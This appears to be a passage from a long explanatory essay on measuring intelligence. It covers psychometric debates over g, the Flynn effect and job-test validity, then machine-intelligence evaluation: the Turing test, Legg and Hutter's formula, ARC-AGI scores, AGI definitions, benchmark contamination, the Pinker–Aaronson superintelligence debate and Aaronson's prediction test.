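Sackett and colleagues accept the formula but say that psychologists have applied it to the wrong studies. In about 80% of the studies, the people tested already had the job, and employers had rarely used the test to hire them. These employees' scores should therefore vary nearly as much as applicants' scores. Psychologists had nonetheless applied large values of u, taken from studies of applicants, to all the studies.

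Ones and Viswesvaran (2023) reply in *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection* that this is an assumption and that the data contradict it. Most of the studies behind the new estimate used a US Employment Service test battery whose manual lists how much scores varied in each sample. Hunter had compared those figures with the variation in the working population and found that employees' scores varied much less. Sackett and colleagues considered his figures implausible. Ones and Viswesvaran also argue that omitting a correction out of caution only biases the estimate downwards.

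Both sides may be partly right, but about different decades. Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates and General Mental Ability*, analysed 649 correlations from four periods and found that people who apply for the same job have become more alike in ability. They attribute this to employers now using degrees as a filter. Comparing employees with the whole population therefore exaggerates how much an intelligence test helps employers choose among today's applicants, and in about 75% of cases the proper correction for range restriction is now minimal.

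A lower correlation between test scores and job performance today needn't mean that ability matters less at work. If universities and employers have already sorted people by ability, those tested afterward will differ less in ability, which lowers the correlation. The relationship is real, but its size depends heavily on which people are compared.

### Measurement invariance and the Flynn effect

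Test scores can be compared fairly between groups only if the test has measurement invariance, which means that people with the same ability have the same expected score whichever group they belong to. Suppose a child's expected score is 10 + 2 × ability in one generation and 13 + 2 × ability in the next, perhaps because schools now teach similar puzzles. Children of equal ability would then score three points higher on average in the second generation, so a rise in the average score would not show that ability had risen. To test for invariance, a researcher fits the same factor model to both groups, requires the loadings and intercepts to be equal, and checks whether the model still fits.

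The Flynn effect is the rise in IQ scores that the researcher James Flynn documented in many countries. IQ scores have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. According to *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)*, scores worldwide rose by about 30 points between 1909 and 2013, with larger gains in fluid reasoning (35 points) than in crystallized knowledge (25 points). Taken at face value, this means that an average person of 1909 would score about 70 by the standards of 2013. Psychologists associate that score with intellectual disability, but few people believe that half of the population in 1909 was intellectually disabled.

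If g had risen, scores on each subtest should have risen in proportion to its loading on g, so a subtest with a loading of 0.8 should have gained twice as much as one with 0.4. *To g or Not to g?* (2026) tested this with 1,187 American children who took versions of the same intelligence test between 1957 and 1999. Scores on puzzle and picture subtests rose more than their loadings implied, and scores on verbal subtests rose less. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* reported that scores in Austria rose between 2005 and 2018 even though the correlations between tests weakened.

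Many tests are also not invariant between generations. *Confirming the Cognition of Rising Scores* gives an example from series completion, in which people work out what comes next in a pattern, and suggests that researchers can predict which items will show the biggest gains. People may have become much better at a particular kind of abstract thinking without becoming more intelligent in general. That would still be a real improvement, but a narrower one than the total score seems to show.

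German students' scores in fluid reasoning fell between 2012 and 2022 on a test that passed the check for invariance, so the fall is better evidence of a change in ability than many of the larger, earlier rises.

### One cause or many

Spearman attributed the positive correlations to a "common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)", which leaves open whether g is a single thing. Psychologists also disagree about whether g causes test scores or only summarises them. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the two views with thermometers and an economic index. If someone takes readings in many places with several mediocre thermometers, the factor that the readings share is temperature, which causes them. An economic index summarises many figures but doesn't cause any of them.

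Researchers who regard g as a cause have suggested that it is mental energy, mental speed or working memory, among other things. None of these proposals has won general acceptance in a hundred years. That is good reason to consider explanations of g that don't need a single cause, though it doesn't show that there isn't one.

The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed one in 1916. In his sampling model, the mind has a great many small, independent processes, and each test draws on some of them. Two tests correlate because they draw on some of the same processes. Suppose there are 10,000 equally important processes, and vocabulary uses a random 6,400 of them, puzzles 4,900 and arithmetic 3,600. Vocabulary and puzzles will then share about 3,136 processes (64% of 4,900). Their correlation is the number they share divided by the square root of the product of their totals:

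3,136 / √(6,400 × 4,900) = 0.56

The same calculation gives 0.48 for vocabulary and arithmetic, and 0.42 for puzzles and arithmetic. A single factor produced the same correlations earlier. A psychologist who saw only the correlations would extract the same loadings, although nothing in this imaginary mind corresponds to g.

Van der Maas and his colleagues have their own alternative, mutualism, which they adapted from equations for populations of species that help each other to grow. A child with a larger vocabulary can follow more explanations and so learns to reason better, and better reasoning helps her work out the meanings of new words. In the model, each ability grows until it reaches its own limit plus a contribution from the others. For two abilities, x₁ and x₂, with limits K₁ and K₂, the end point is

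x₁ = K₁ + cx₂ and x₂ = K₂ + cx₁

where c is the strength of the help. Even if the limits are completely unrelated and equally varied, the abilities end up with a correlation of 2c / (1 + c²). With c = 0.3, that is 0.55. When all abilities help one another equally, the model implies exactly the same correlations as a single factor with equal loadings.

### Evidence that could separate the models

Correlations measured at one moment can't decide the matter, so researchers need other evidence. If the sampling model is right, a test that uses only a few processes should have a low loading on g. Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck objected that some very narrow tests have high loadings, and that brain damage sometimes destroys one ability while sparing the rest. Van der Maas and colleagues doubt that the evidence for these objections is robust. The processes that a test uses are also hard to count,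 so a defender of the model can say that a test that looks narrow uses many.

Mutualism predicts that cognitive abilities help each other grow. Kievit, Lindenberger and colleagues (2017), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development*, studied 785 people aged 14 to 25 and tested 566 of them twice, about a year and a half apart. People who started with higher vocabulary scores gained more in reasoning, and vice versa. A mutualism model described these changes better than a model in which g drives both.

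The statistics behind such findings are disputed. In *Inconclusive mutually reinforcing effects between associative learning and fluid intelligence*, Sorjonen, Melin and Melin (2026) examined a similar claim by Ren and colleagues about 160 Chinese schoolchildren. They couldn't get the original data, so they simulated data with the same correlations. If one ability boosts the growth of another, running the analysis backwards in time should turn the positive effect negative. The effect stayed positive, and a model in which neither ability affected the other fitted very well. Sorjonen and colleagues think the vocabulary and reasoning result may be an artefact too. This weakens some of the best evidence for mutualism, but it isn't evidence that mutualism is false.

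*Beyond Structure and Change* (Demetriou, Spanoudis and colleagues, 2026) questions whether differences between children show how any one child develops. Fast typists usually make fewer mistakes than slow ones, for example, but a given typist makes more mistakes when she speeds up. In four studies of children aged about 4 to 17, the researchers found a strong g when they compared children with one another, but it was only very weakly related to how individual children changed. In one study, the children who improved across many tasks in the first year were not the ones who did so in the second.

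These results count against the idea that g makes all of a child's abilities grow together. They don't refute the more modest view that some lasting feature of the brain makes one person better than another at most tasks. They are also compatible with mutualism, because weak help between a few abilities is enough to produce positive correlations among all of them, though this flexibility makes the theory harder to refute.

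An experiment would be more informative than any of these observations. Researchers could teach one group of children vocabulary for several years and see whether their reasoning improved more than a control group's. Mutualism predicts that it would, at least slightly. So far, training one ability has usually improved only closely related ones, which van der Maas and colleagues regard as consistent with the weak links in their model. All three explanations could be partly true.

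Schools can use test scores to identify pupils who are likely to struggle without knowing what g is, because the scores predict grades equally well either way. The cause of g matters more to people trying to make children more intelligent. If g has a single cause, it makes sense to look for it and try to change it. If mutualism is right, no such cause exists and they could waste decades looking for it, but good early teaching in one subject might gradually help with the others.

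## Testing machine intelligence

Binet assumed that all the children he tested had some intelligence and tried to find out how much. With a machine, people dispute whether it has any, and there are no teachers' opinions to check a test against. Researchers have tried having people converse with the machine, defining intelligence mathematically, measuring how efficiently a machine learns something new, and giving it tests and jobs that people do. A machine can do very well by one of these methods and badly by another.

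### The imitation game

Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with two hidden witnesses, a human and a machine. Both try to convince the judge that they are the human, and the machine passes if judges can't reliably tell which is which. Turing thought the test would be very general because a judge can ask about almost any human activity that people can discuss.

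Machines failed the Turing test for decades. From the 1990s, an annual competition called the Loebner Prize offered a grand prize for a program that reliably fooled its expert judges. According to *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), the competition ended in 2020 without anyone winning the grand prize.

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the game with 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people recruited online. Each judge chatted with a human and a machine side by side for five minutes and then said which was the human. This is how often judges chose the machine, over 1,023 games:

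| Machine | Chosen as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with a persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, with a persona | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 21% |

The persona was a set of instructions to behave like an introverted nineteen-year-old who likes video games, writes very short messages and knows little about the world. ELIZA is a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules. Jones and Bergen included it because inattentive judges would choose any machine as the human about half the time, which would make it seem to pass. The judges chose ELIZA only 23% of the time, so they could spot a crude program.

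Judges chose GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of the games, an odd result for a test of indistinguishability. If they had been unable to tell it from a person, they would have chosen it about half the time. They responded to a difference between the two but misread it, because GPT-4.5 matched their idea of a human better than the actual people did.

Few of the judges tested anything that Turing would have called thinking. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Many cited a witness's writing style to explain their verdicts, and those who called a witness human because it didn't know something were among the more accurate. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) mentions a human who failed a Turing test because a judge thought no human would know so much about Shakespeare. A clever machine therefore has to hide some of its abilities to pass.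 Jones and Bergen conclude that the test directly measures humanlikeness and should count as one piece of evidence about intelligence among others.

ELIZA's score also supports the old complaint that the test measures how easily people are fooled. Turing predicted that by about 2000, an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. Judges were right 77% of the time against ELIZA, a program from 1966, which is close to Turing's figure. Some chose ELIZA because they thought an AI system wouldn't be so rude, so they weren't simply gullible, but rudeness isn't evidence of intelligence. In an earlier experiment, ELIZA fooled 22% of judges and the best version of GPT-3.5 fooled 20%. Hardly anyone thinks ELIZA is as intelligent as GPT-3.5, so a test that ranks ELIZA higher has a serious problem with construct validity.

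### Block's lookup table

The philosopher Ned Block argued in 1981 that even a perfect performance on the Turing test wouldn't show intelligence. He imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length. When the judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. The machine would pass the test just by looking up answers, and any intelligence in them would belong to the people who wrote them.

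Nobody could build this machine. If the judge can say any of 1,000 sensible things at each turn, there are 10³⁰ possible sequences of remarks after 10 turns and 10⁸¹ after 27, more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. But Block only needs the machine to be logically possible, because his point is about what "intelligent" means.

Legg and Hutter accept that the same objection applies to every test that looks only at behaviour, including their own. They reply that they "simply do not care" how a machine gets its results. If a gigantic table could solve a huge range of problems, they would consider that an amazing ability and call it intelligence. They also describe David Dowe's proposal to require that the machine store its knowledge in compressed form, which would exclude the table. Dowe's answer seems better for people who want intelligence to explain good performance,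 as most psychologists do, but it requires testers to look inside the machine.

A small version of Block's machine is easy to build. A program that has memorised the answers to one exam is a lookup table for that exam, and developers can create one by accident.

### Legg and Hutter's formula

Legg and Hutter wanted a definition that would apply equally to a person, a dog or a program. They collected experts' informal definitions and condensed them into one: intelligence is the ability to achieve goals across a wide range of environments. They then turned this into a formula:

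Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- **π** is the agent, which is any rule for choosing the next action given everything that has happened so far.
- **μ** is an environment, a rule that determines what the agent observes and how much reward it gets after each action. One of their examples is a game in which a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if she is right.
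- **E** is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- **K(μ)** is the complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it. The program has to run on some particular computer, which they call the reference machine.
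- **2^(−K(μ))** is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- **Υ** (the Greek letter upsilon) is the agent's intelligence.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because they think intelligent reasoners prefer simple explanations. Asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone says 10, and 10 is the correct answer on intelligence tests. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, but 58 for k = 5.

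Some of the results are sensible. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low, because chess is only one environment and a fairly complex one. A crude program that mostly repeats whatever action has been rewarded before scores higher, because that works a little almost everywhere. AIXI scores highest. It is a theoretical agent, impossible to run on any computer, that considers every possible environment and always picks the action with the highest expected reward.

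No computer can calculate Υ either, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program that does something. Legg and Hutter don't regard this as a fault, because they think a definition should capture the concept as cleanly as possible and researchers can then look for tests that approximate it. Bridgman took the opposite view, that a concept without a procedure has no meaning. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Veness tried to build a practical test by running agents in a sample of randomly generated environments.

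The choice of reference machine causes more trouble. Suppose only three environments matter. Agent A succeeds completely in the first and gets nothing in the others, while agent B does the opposite. One reference machine describes the three environments in 1, 2 and 3 bits, and another describes them in 3, 1 and 2 bits:

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
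| **Weights on one machine** | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| **Weights on the other** | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.75 |

A is more intelligent on one machine and B on the other, although neither agent has changed.

Legg and Hutter knew that this could happen, but expected the choice between simple reference machines to make little difference for highly intelligent agents. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the choice can change scores almost arbitrarily unless the machine is restricted in some way. They imagine an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows a chosen rule, but permanently stops all reward once the agent breaks it. On a suitable reference machine, this environment has such a short program that it outweighs all the others. An agent that follows the rule then scores arbitrarily close to the maximum,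 even if the rule is to do nothing. They also proved that AIXI scores close to zero on some machines.

Those machines are contrived, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of "natural" that would rule them out. Requiring the machine to be easy to simulate on some standard computer still leaves the choice of standard computer arbitrary. Leike and Hutter conclude that the intelligence score is entirely subjective. That seems right about the formula alone, though a researcher who fixes an ordinary reference machine in advance can still learn something from comparing agents on it.

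Some critics reject the weighting altogether. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to simplicity. The psychologists who assembled IQ tests had to decide how much vocabulary should count compared with puzzles. Legg and Hutter hoped to settle such questions with mathematics, but someone still has to choose the weighting.

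### Learning efficiency and the ARC tests

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued against measuring intelligence by skill at a single task, because developers can reach high skill at almost any one task with enough training data. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its initial knowledge, the amount of experience it has had, and how different the new tasks are. If two people start with the same knowledge and become equally good at chess, one in a month and the other in ten years, a test of chess skill would rate them the same, but Chollet's definition counts the faster learner as more intelligent.

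Legg and Hutter agree that fast learning matters, but they leave computing resources out of their definition of intelligence. They point out that if a rat could reason as well as a human, people wouldn't call it more intelligent than the human just because its brain was smaller.

Chollet's ARC-AGI tests try to measure learning on problems that the test-taker has never seen. Each puzzle in the first two versions shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The third version, which appeared in March 2026, consists of games without instructions. The player sees only a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of permitted actions, and has to discover both the rules and the goal (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*).

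The scoring compares the number of actions the player takes to finish each level, including exploratory ones, with a human baseline. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives the range for one level as 0%, for a very inefficient player, to 115%, for one more efficient than the baseline. The overall score ranges from 0% to 100%.

AI systems have improved on these tests extremely fast. On the hidden puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, the winning entry in the annual competition scored 24.03% in 2025 and 91.25% in 2026, as Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports. The competition's entries have to run offline. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) reached 87.22% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2 with an openly available model and four modest graphics cards. On ARC-AGI-3, the best verified score for a leading model was 0.51% in March 2026 and 7.78% in July. These are later results:

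| Model | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December) | 81.2% | – |

A harness is the software around a model that shows it the game, stores information and carries out its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference between the columns. With the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. The provider's harness preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories.

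OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company's staff were puzzled when GPT-5.6 Sol did badly at simple games, because the model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics. When they let it retain its reasoning and condense its history, its score tripled. It finished all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

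The choice of harness matters when interpreting a model's failures. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a survey from March 2026, argued that a machine that succeeds at what humans find hard and fails at what they find easy must be relying on surface features rather than the abstract reasoning people use. GPT-5.6 Sol showed exactly this pattern, but part of its trouble was that the standard harness discarded its reasoning after every move. A person who lost her train of thought that often would also play badly. The standard harness is a fair way to compare companies' models because it treats them all alike, but the provider's harness seems fairer for comparing a model with a human, who remembers what she was thinking.

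The organisation behind the tests, ARC Prize, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. This shows that it can learn these games as efficiently as a human, if efficiency means using few actions and the test run's cost of roughly $19,000 is ignored. It doesn't show that the model can acquire any skill a human can. According to Faisal, ARC Prize plans a fourth version of the tests for early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

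*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) states that the designers want every version to be "easy for humans, hard for AI". They choose tasks much as Binet chose his, except that theirs have to separate machines from people. A low score therefore shows a weakness in the machine, but not how intelligent it is overall. Someone could just as well collect tasks that are easy for machines and hard for people, such as multiplying twenty-digit numbers in a second, and every human would score zero.

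High scores can mislead too. Faisal reports that a model with only 76 million adjustable numbers, which its developers trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. That model probably couldn't learn much else. Zeng and colleagues got about 99% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games by adding software that makes a model write each game's rules as a program and test them. They reran low-scoring games with another model and kept the better result, which somewhat inflates the total, and anyone can study the public games in advance. But Astra scored 99.9% on games that ARC Prize does not publish, so very high scores are possible without those advantages.

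### Human abilities and paid work

Perhaps the simplest idea is to give machines the tests that psychologists already use on people. Legg and Hutter discuss a proposal by Bringsjord and Schimanski to call an agent intelligent if it excels at all established tests of human intelligence, but object that these tests rely on the assumption that whoever does well on them can do many other things too. This is usually true of a child who can continue number series. But a program might consist of separate routines for number series, shapes and verbal analogies, and be almost useless outside the test.

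Dan Hendrycks and colleagues answered part of this objection in *A Definition of AGI* (2025) by covering many more abilities. They define AGI as an AI system that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They derived ten equally weighted areas from the hierarchical model of human intelligence, which places broad abilities below g. The areas include general knowledge, mathematics, working memory and speed. GPT-4 scored 27% overall, and GPT-5 scored a little under 60%. GPT-5 did well in mathematics but scored zero for storing new long-term memories.

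The profile of strengths and weaknesses is more useful than the total score. A system that was perfect in nine areas but could store no new memories would score 90%, yet an employer would have to explain the job to it again every day. There is also little reason to expect human categories to fit machines, because psychologists found the broad abilities by looking at which scores rise and fall together across people. In people, a good memory for digits tends to go with good reasoning, but a pocket calculator can store digits without being able to reason.

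Other researchers test whether a machine can do a job instead of testing its abilities. In October 2025 Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid for. Evaluators judge whether the result is at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported a success rate of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

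Such a score is harder to reach by tricks, because every project is different and each result must be good enough for a client to use. But the index sets a strange standard for intelligence. It compares the machine's work on each project with a specialist's, and an intelligent person chosen at random would fail nearly all of the projects. Failure is therefore weak evidence that a machine lacks intelligence, while success across many kinds of project is fairly strong evidence that it has some general ability.

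The research group Epoch AI got a less favorable result in the same month. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and staff graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, stop at their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

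The two results are compatible. A freelance project usually comes with a fairly complete description of what the client wants, whereas an employee at a research group has to decide what is worth reporting. Epoch also used a strict pass mark. GPT-6.2 Astra earned 65% of the marks on average and Fable 5.2 earned 82%, so most of the work was acceptable even though no task passed as a whole.

These tests are expensive and depend on the graders' judgement. A different employer might have accepted some of the work that Epoch rejected. Researchers would want to know how often independent graders agree before treating such grades as measurements.

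### What benchmark scores measure

Most claims about machine intelligence rest on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. In *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models to check whether each measured what its makers said it did. The reviewers often found loose definitions of the ability being tested, and only 16% of the studies used statistical tests to compare models. Much of the work of validating these benchmarks had barely started by the standards that Cronbach and Meehl set for psychologists in 1955.

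A common problem is contamination, which happens when a benchmark's questions get into a model's training data. Suppose a model can answer 60% of questions of a certain kind without having seen them, but it has memorised the answers to 30 of a test's 100 questions from its training data. It gets those 30 right and 60% of the other 70, for a score of 72%. Nobody can tell from the score alone that 12 of those points came from a small lookup table of the kind Block imagined.

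Researchers can detect contamination by writing new questions of the same type and difficulty. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang and colleagues did this for a well-known set of school arithmetic problems. Several families of models did noticeably worse on the new problems, while the strongest models did about equally well on both sets. Contamination had therefore raised some scores, but it didn't explain the best ones. Hidden test sets, such as ARC's, also help prevent contamination, though model designers still learn from repeated attempts what sort of puzzle to expect.

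Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, once separated good models from bad ones, but all the leading models now do very well on it. Gema and colleagues estimated in *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) that about 6.5% of its questions contain errors, such as a wrong answer in the key. If that is right, a model that always gave the true answer would score around 94%, and a higher score may only mean that a model has learnt the mistakes. The survey of ARC research noted in March 2026 that models scoring over 90% in many MMLU subjects were still below 20% on ARC-AGI-2, and concluded that broad knowledge and reasoning about new problems are separate challenges. Nine months later a system had passed 90% on ARC-AGI-2 as well, so the gap reflected the models of that time more than a permanent limit.

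If benchmarks measure a general ability, models that do well on one should do well on others. Ilić and Gignac tested this on 591 models and 12 tests in *Evidence of Interrelated Cognitive-like Capabilities in Large Language Models* (2024). Scores on different tests correlated positively, as they do in people, and the researchers found a general factor. Larger models tended to score higher on it. Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 models on 27 tasks in *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities* (2023) and found that three factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling, fitted the scores better than one did.

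A general factor across models is weaker evidence than it looks. If researchers gave a dozen tests to children aged 5 to 15, all the scores would correlate strongly because older children do better at nearly everything, even if children of the same age showed no such pattern. Models differ enormously in size and amount of training data, and these differences may make their scores correlate in the same way. Many of the models that researchers download are also slightly altered copies of each other, so a sample of 591 models contains far fewer than 591 independent cases. A better test would compare models of similar size and training to see whether those that do better in one ability also do better in the rest.

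Epoch's study makes one such comparison, though with only two models. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly level on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, but they scored 17 points apart on Epoch's own work. Among the most capable models, the general score seems not to capture some differences that an employer would notice.

### Whether superintelligence is a coherent idea

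If machines can have measurable general intelligence, it seems natural to ask whether one could have far more of it than any human. The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks the concept of such a "superintelligence" is incoherent, and he and Aaronson debate this in Aaronson's *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*

Aaronson passed on to Pinker an objection from the writer Sarah Constantin. Pinker defends g as a valid measure, and it correlates with physical traits such as cortical thickness. Constantin asked why g, if it measures something real, shouldn't still make sense somewhat above the highest level yet seen in a human.

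Pinker replied that g describes differences among people within the narrow range they occupy, and has nothing to do with AI. He compared it to a magazine's overall rating of cars. A car with a more powerful engine may well have a better sound system, but the rating doesn't explain how engines work, and nobody could design a supervehicle by extrapolating it. He added that if superintelligence means extremely high scores on IQ tests, it has existed since the 1970s, because a few lines of code could already recall strings of digits far better than any person.

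Pinker is right that g offers no instructions for building anything, and his example of the digits shows how badly a human test can fail on a machine. But Constantin's argument doesn't need g to be a single thing in the head. Even if Thomson was right that g reflects a great many small processes, a machine might have better versions of nearly all of them, and it would then beat every human at nearly every mental task. However, nobody can infer from g that such a machine is possible, because all the evidence for g comes from human brains.

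Aaronson's defence doesn't depend on g. By "coherent" he means roughly that we could recognise the thing if we saw it, so a perpetual motion machine is coherent even though it is physically impossible. Superintelligence, for him, might be a mind as far beyond the mathematician John von Neumann as von Neumann was beyond an average person. He sees no reason to think the human brain is near any physical limit, since the width of the birth canal and a limited energy supply restricted its size, and evolution never selected for skill at number theory.

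Pinker called this the "Potter-Stewart-pornography standard" and thought it a poor one for science because it combines the subjective with the hypothetical. He argued that he could equally claim he would recognise a square circle, since it would have four equal perpendicular sides and every point on it would be the same distance from the centre. He compared superintelligence to Superman's powers, which anyone can imagine but which correspond to nothing real.

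This is a fair criticism of the phrase "I'd know it if I saw it". Stewart was at least judging an actual film. There is no superintelligence to judge yet, so nobody can check whether people's judgements would match. Aaronson can meet the objection by listing achievements in advance. He comes close to this elsewhere in the exchange when he asks what happens once machines "can do everything important that we can do, much better than we can". People will argue about what is important, but any particular list gives observers something to check. Unlike the description of a square circle, such a list does not contradict itself.

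Pinker also argued on empirical grounds that AI's successes came from engineers working on one specific problem at a time, and that even driving a car had proved very difficult. Aaronson answered that a nineteenth-century sceptic could have said the same about a device that plays music, sends letters and does calculations, and would have been wrong about the computer. Events since then favour Aaronson, because engineers have not had to build a separate machine for each task. GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture and also finished a Pokémon game, and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, while working with Claude, a general-purpose model.

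Neither model is superintelligent by Aaronson's description, and Epoch's staff would not yet give a leading model one of their own jobs. Pinker's last doubt was whether anyone would have an economic reason to build a machine that does everything, when building a tool that does one thing well is hard enough. That question is about costs and demand, so people who mean the same thing by "superintelligence" can still disagree about it.

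## Testing whether human choices can be predicted

Aaronson's replacement question is how accurately an outside observer could predict a person's choices. This covers only the "free" part of free will, and even that part is hard to test properly, because some successful predictions don't count against anyone's freedom. One example is the prediction that a woman won't eat a berry she knows is deadly.

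### The sealed envelope

Alice can't let Bob open her sealed envelope before he acts, because if he reads that he will order soup, he can order salad. Bob can only defy a prediction he has read, so people who take this as proof that nobody can predict him are mistaken.

How impressive Alice's predictions are depends on how often they are right, how far ahead she writes them and what they are about. Aaronson expects that 99% accuracy would disturb people but 51% would not, since people must be somewhat predictable for advertisers and demagogues to have anything to exploit. He wants to know whether a method predicts better than his grandmother could. A prediction made a minute ahead is more threatening than one made a tenth of a second ahead, when Bob has time only for a reflex. Aaronson suspects that a machine that predicted Bob's choice of dinner and socks but regularly missed his life-changing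 decisions would only slightly shake people's sense of their own freedom.

He sets these conditions for a fair test:

- **An outside observer.** The predictor is a separate physical system. It knows at the start only what kind of thing Bob is, for instance a human being.
- **Any technology that physics allows.** It doesn't matter whether anyone could build the machine in the next thousand years. But it can't send signals faster than light or consult God.
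- **No harm to Bob.** Otherwise Alice could shoot him and correctly predict that he will lie still. She also can't replace his neurons with microchips, because the question is whether she could predict him as he was before.
- **Shared inputs.** The machine receives a copy of what Bob sees and hears, so that it doesn't fail merely because his phone rang.
- **Calibrated probabilities.** The machine may give probabilities instead of certainties, but of the things to which it gives 60%, about 60% must happen.

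Calibration alone is too easy a test of prediction. If Bob orders fish on half of all days, a machine that forecasts a 50% chance every morning is perfectly calibrated, even though its forecasts don't distinguish the days he orders fish from the days he doesn't. Aaronson therefore also requires a demonstration that no further measurement would improve the forecasts.

In his formal version, D stands for the true probabilities of Bob's future behaviour, meaning those that someone who knew the exact physical state of Bob and his surroundings would give. E stands for the machine's estimates. The machine succeeds if, with a probability of at least 1 − δ,

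‖E − D‖ < ε

where ‖E − D‖ is the largest gap between the two probabilities for any event. Aaronson calls a class of systems "mechanistic" if, however small we make ε and δ, some machine can succeed after observing a member of the class for long enough. Otherwise he calls the class "free". Thermostats, digital computers and radioactive atoms all count as mechanistic.

### A game with two keys

Nobody can build Alice's machine yet, but a crude version of the game is easy to play. Aaronson wrote a program that asks a person to press G or H in any order and predicts each press. It only looks for patterns, such as whether the person has more often followed GGGH with G or with H, and it was right about 70% of the time. *PHYS771 Lecture 18* describes a class at Berkeley playing the game with the keys "f" and "d". The program predicted 70 to 80% of the presses correctly, and Aaronson couldn't beat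 it himself even though he knew exactly how it worked.

People are bad at pressing keys at random, mainly because they switch keys too often. If someone switches 70% of the time, a program that always predicts a switch will be right 70% of the time.

Suppose the program guesses 140 of 200 presses. Guessing blindly, it would average 100 hits, with a standard deviation of

√(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 7.07

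The extra 40 hits put the score about 5.7 standard deviations above chance (40 / 7.07). Blind guessing would score that high less than once in 100 million games, so even a short game can show that a person's choices are partly predictable.

One student held the program's accuracy to exactly 50%. When the class asked for his secret, he said that he "just used his free will". That score doesn't show free will, because a fair coin, which nobody thinks has free will, would have done equally well. Any program has a 50% chance of guessing each toss, whatever rule it follows. The student might also have been pressing one key for the odd digits of pi and the other for the even ones. A friend who knew the trick could then have predicted every press, even though the program would have found no pattern.

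He may also have been lucky. Even if the program could guess 55% of a student's presses correctly in the long run, it would get 100 or fewer out of 200 right in about 9% of games, and in a whole class there is a good chance of this happening to somebody. A failed prediction shows only that one method didn't find a pattern with the information it had.

### Models trained on human behaviour

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, a language model that the researchers trained further on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychological experiments. They kept a tenth of the participants out of the training data for testing. Centaur had to predict each of these people's next choice from the experiment's instructions and the person's earlier choices.

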